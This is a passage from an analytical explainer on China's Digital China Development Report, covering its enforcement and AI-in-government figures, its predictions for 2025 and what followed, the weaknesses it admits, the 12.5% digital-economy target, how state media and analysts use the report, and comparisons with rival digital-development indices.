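The edition contains no results from tests of AI models and no count of AI incidents. It doesn't discuss loss of human control over AI or its use to make biological or chemical weapons. The NDA does report general enforcement figures for 2024, when regulators summoned 11,159 websites and platforms for talks, warned or fined 4,046 of them, and had 107,802 accounts closed, but it doesn't say how many of these cases involved AI.

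The report's account of AI in government has the same gap. The NDA estimates, from what it calls an incomplete count, that automated replies took over nearly a third of the work of staff who deal with the public, and that automatic routing and checking of applications replaced nearly half. It gives no source for these figures and no error rates, although a wrong answer about a benefit or permit could do real harm. It also reports that provinces and cities were building large models for public services, but doesn't explain how they test the models.

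CCPIT's account of the full text of the 2025 edition lists three challenges: gaps in core technologies, the need for wider and deeper use of digital tools, and a security governance system that needs strengthening. Neither this account nor Gao's mentions model evaluations, AI incidents or loss of control, but news summaries this short could easily omit these topics.

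## What policy does the report signal, and how have analysts used and judged it?

The report ends with an outlook for the coming year, which mostly repeats policy the government has already announced. The NDA began the main text of the 2024 edition with lines from the Government Work Report of March 2025, including a call to continue "AI Plus", the policy of spreading AI through every industry and public service. The closing chapter repeats AI Plus as an expectation for 2025.

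The NDA also announced its plans for 2026 about five months before the full text of the 2025 edition came out. Its head, Liu Liehong, told a conference in December 2025 that 2026 would be the "year of releasing the value of data", as Gao reported. A few days later, CCTV News's *National Data Administration* (2026) listed the agency's priorities, including AI datasets for 16 sectors such as healthcare, scientific research and transport. The outlook is therefore better evidence of what the NDA considers important than of what it will do next.

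### The outlook for 2025 and what happened

The NDA made five predictions for 2025, none of them with a number:

- **Online culture:** the Party would find new ways to spread its theories online, and "positive energy" on the internet would grow.
- **AI Plus:** AI would become a "new engine" of growth, with more datasets and wider use of "embodied" AI, meaning robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the physical world.
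- **A national data market:** China would gain more data exchanges, data companies and "trusted data spaces", in which organisations use each other's data under agreed rules.
- **Data infrastructure:** trials would speed up, and a national network would pool, monitor and schedule computing power.
- **International cooperation:** digital trade would grow steadily, and China would have more influence over international rules.

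Predictions this vague are hard to get wrong, but some have stronger evidence than others, and AI Plus has the most. The number of generative AI users more than doubled in 2025, and the NDA and 26 ministries chose 72 lead organisations and set 140 dataset-building tasks, according to Gao. CCTV News reports that Chinese companies released more than 330 humanoid robot models and made 18.58 million service robots, up 16.1%. Those figures measure supply, so they don't show how much useful work the robots do.

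In August 2025, the State Council went further than the NDA by issuing a policy document on AI Plus. *2025数字生态指数* (Peking University's National Engineering Laboratory for Big Data Analysis and Applications, 2025) quotes the document's aim of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" in which people and machines work together. The document's targets are for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The report's count of generative AI users, about 43% of the population at the end of 2025, is a different measure because it doesn't cover devices or business use.

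The report then used the State Council's wording. According to CCPIT, the NDA wrote in the 2025 edition that it expected the "intelligent economy" to take shape faster in 2026. It hadn't used that term in the previous outlook.

There was also much activity around the data market. The NDA counted 21 policy documents on data in 2024, and the CAC credits the NDA with promoting 40 in 2025, as Zhang (2026) reported in *2025年我国年度数据生产量达52.26ZB*. A national platform has registered more than 160,000 public data resources, products and services, and 257 provincial and city governments run open data sites. Xiang and Gao (2026), in *2026数博会映照“十五五”数字经济发展新图景*, report 482,000 data companies at the end of 2025, up 17.9%. None of these figures measures the value of the data traded, so they don't show whether buyers and sellers use the market much.

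Progress on infrastructure is harder to judge. In 2024, 18 cities tested six competing designs for sharing data, and the NDA wrote that the technology still needed to converge. Zhang reports that 2025 trials of one design, trusted data spaces, covered 13 cities, 22 industries and 28 companies. The eight national computing hubs now hold 80% of intelligent computing power, according to Gao, although the state can schedule only a small part of the national total.

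Digital trade grew in 2025, but growth slowed in at least one part of it, cross-border e-commerce. This rose by 5.7% in the first half of the year, according to Zhu (2026) in *数字中国建设持续赋能，有力驱动数字贸易提质增速*, compared with the 10.8% the NDA reported for 2024. Gao reports that the NDA led work on four international standards, on subjects such as metadata and data quality.

The prediction about online culture is the hardest to test, and the CAC, not the NDA, is mainly responsible for that area. CCPIT's short summary of the outlook for 2026 doesn't mention it. The summary lists the intelligent economy, better digital services, closer international cooperation, and computing power that is larger, more integrated and greener.

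The usual measure of whether computing centres are getting "greener" is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses, so lower is better. The NDA gave an average of 1.46 for computing centres in 2024 and 1.34 for 2025, but the second figure covers only "ultra-large" facilities. Large sites tend to be more efficient, so the two figures can't be used to measure how much the whole sector improved.

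### The weaknesses the NDA admits

In the 2024 edition, the NDA listed China's digital weaknesses just before its predictions, and the two lists largely match. For example, it wrote that data infrastructure urgently needed to be built faster, then predicted that it would be. The list of weaknesses is therefore partly an agenda for the agency's own work.

The NDA wrote that research on core digital technologies was poorly connected to industry and that the domestic computing ecosystem was immature. It also reported that imports of chipmaking equipment grew by 21% in 2024, and imports of computer parts by 62.6%. The NDA presented these increases as signs of thriving digital trade, but they also suggest that Chinese manufacturers still rely heavily on foreign suppliers. Some buyers may have been stocking up ahead of tighter export controls.

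Wu, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed China's information technology industry from 2015 to 2025 in *我国新一代信息技术产业发展回顾与展望*. They found that China made too few of its own core components, lagged in advanced chipmaking and depended on others for high-end software.

The NDA also admitted that digital development was uneven across regions, and its figures show the gap widening. Eastern China earned 73.6% of digital industry revenue in 2024, and its revenue grew by 6.5%, compared with 4.2% in central China, 2.5% in the north-east and 0.8% in the west. The government steers new data centres to the west, but hosting them doesn't seem to have brought the region much of the industry's income.

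Strict data controls protect personal information and state secrets, but they make it harder for companies to combine and sell the data that the NDA wants to turn into a source of growth. More investment won't settle this conflict between data security and data use, and the NDA admitted that China hadn't yet found the right balance in practice.

In 2024 the government issued a regulation that strengthened the protection of personal information and "important data", but it also made some data transfers abroad easier. Free-trade zones in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere published "negative lists" of the data that needs clearance before it leaves the country. The NDA wrote that data security problems were frequent and that China urgently needed better defences against attacks from abroad.

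Two of the three challenges in the 2025 edition, gaps in core technologies and weak security governance, repeat concerns from the year before. But the NDA didn't attach a measure or a deadline to the weaknesses in its 2024 list, so it is hard to hold the agency accountable for fixing them.

### The 12.5% target

The government's main target for the digital economy comes from planning documents, not from the Digital China Development Report. According to CCPIT, the 2026 Government Work Report set the goal of raising the digital economy's core industries to 12.5% of GDP. Xiang and Gao give the deadline as 2030, the end of the 15th Five-Year Plan period.

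To rise from about 10.5% of GDP in 2025 to 12.5% in 2030, the core industries would have to grow about 3.5% a year faster than the whole economy. CAICT's figures imply that GDP grew by about 4.2% in 2024 before adjusting for inflation. If that continued, the core industries would need to grow by nearly 8% a year. Digital industry revenue grew more slowly than that in 2024 (5.5%) but faster in 2025 (8.8%). The comparison is rough because revenue and value added can grow at different rates.

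The 12.5% target looks modest compared with the official record. The previous plan aimed to raise the main digital industries' share of the economy from 7.8% in 2020 to 10% in 2025. If the 2020 and 2025 figures are comparable, the share rose by about 2.7 percentage points, while the new target requires a rise of about two. As with any target for a rising share, the industries would have to grow faster than the economy to reach it, a point CCPIT quotes Wang Wei of the National Data Development Research Institute as making.

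### Who uses the report

State media use the report mainly as a source of headline numbers. Qiu, writing for the overseas edition of the People's Daily, led with the rise in the official development index. The Global Times story that CCPIT republished in English led with computing power. It also included an industry analyst's view that China's priority was shifting from building capacity to making it easier to share across regions.

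Gao's Chinese report gives the number format used for the computing power figure, but the English story leaves it out, so foreign readers can't tell that the figure isn't comparable with the 2024 total.

Local governments help circulate the report. Inner Mongolia's data bureau posted the full text of the 2024 edition, in which the NDA names the region as one of the eight computing hubs. Many other places have similar reasons to share it. For example, the NDA praises Hangzhou for its policy on hospitals accepting each other's test results and Chongqing for linking city, district and township government online.

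Zhu, an analyst at the Chinese credit rating agency Dagong, used the 2025 edition to argue that Digital China was "powerfully" driving digital trade. Zhu cited its figures showing that the optical cable network grew from 25 million kilometres in 2015 to 74.99 million, and that internet use rose from 50.3% to 80.1% of the population. The argument is weak because Zhu presents these figures alongside trade data mostly from 2024 and doesn't test whether one caused the other. Better networks probably help online exporters, but foreign demand, prices and exchange rates also affect their sales.

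Zhu also wrote that China ranked second in the world in overall computing power, while Gao reported that ranking for intelligent computing power only. Dagong states in its disclaimer that it doesn't guarantee the accuracy or completeness of the public information it uses, so investors who read the analysis get the official figures without any further check.

Academic researchers also rely on official numbers, so their agreement with the NDA isn't independent confirmation. The Peking University laboratory, for example, gives the same 2024 figures for intelligent computing power and the core AI industry. The laboratory adds its own criticism that some existing computing capacity isn't used effectively even though computing power is in short supply. It doesn't estimate how much capacity this affects.

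None of these users tested the report's figures against independent data. Rival indices are closer to an outside check, but they measure digital development in general and don't assess the report itself.

### Rival indices

Zhang and Xu compared how several indices ranked China and the United States:

| Index | Main subject | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union | Access to communications technology and the skills to use it | 2017 | 80th | 16th |
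| United Nations | Online government services | 2020 | 45th | 9th |
| Huawei | Broadband, cloud computing, connected devices and AI | 2020 | 22nd | 1st |
| Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences | Infrastructure, industry, innovation and governance | 2020 | 3rd | 1st |

The two Chinese indices rank China far higher than the two international ones. Zhang and Xu point to differences in what the indices measure, though bias is another possible reason. The Chinese indices give more weight to new technology and industry, where China is strong, while the international ones give more weight to basic access and public services, which take decades to build.

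In the 2024 edition, the NDA wrote that China's digital government services remained at a "world-leading" level. China ranked 35th in the UN index in 2024, which is hard to describe as world-leading, although it had risen rapidly from 63rd in 2016 and 43rd in 2022.

Zhang and Xu also explain that such indices are hard to compare over time because compilers have to add new technologies to keep them relevant, and each addition changes what the score means. They recommend a stable core of common indicators, with separate ones for local conditions and new developments. The NDA could do the same in its report by continuing the old series whenever it introduces a new one.

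The Peking University index is the closest comparison to the official rankings. The laboratory scores provinces on digital foundations (30%), capability (30%) and application (40%), using specialised indices from its partners. For 2025, Beijing came first with 81 points, followed by Guangdong, Zhejiang, Shanghai and Jiangsu. The CAC's last ranking, for 2022, had the same top five, though with Zhejiang first. The makeup of the top five therefore seems reliable, but their order depends on the method and the year.

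The laboratory's scores also support the NDA's admission of regional imbalance. Beijing scored 93 on capability, which covers skilled workers, innovation and security. Guangdong scored 87, but third-placed Shanghai scored only 56. The method may exaggerate these gaps because, within each of the three areas, it gives more weight to indicators on which a few provinces stand out from the rest.

The laboratory publishes its formulas and main weights, which makes its index easier to examine than the NDA's. But some of the index's data comes from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Didi, and each company's data mostly covers its own customers. Zhang and Xu raised the same concern about a Tencent index, because its results could shift with Tencent's market share.

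In its separate ranking of 159 countries, the laboratory put China ahead of the United States for the first time in 2025. China led on infrastructure and the United States on research talent. Outside regulation, the laboratory updated 27 indicators and reused the previous year's data for the 16 that had no new data. The ranking also uses some national totals, such as the number of internet users, which favours countries with large populations.
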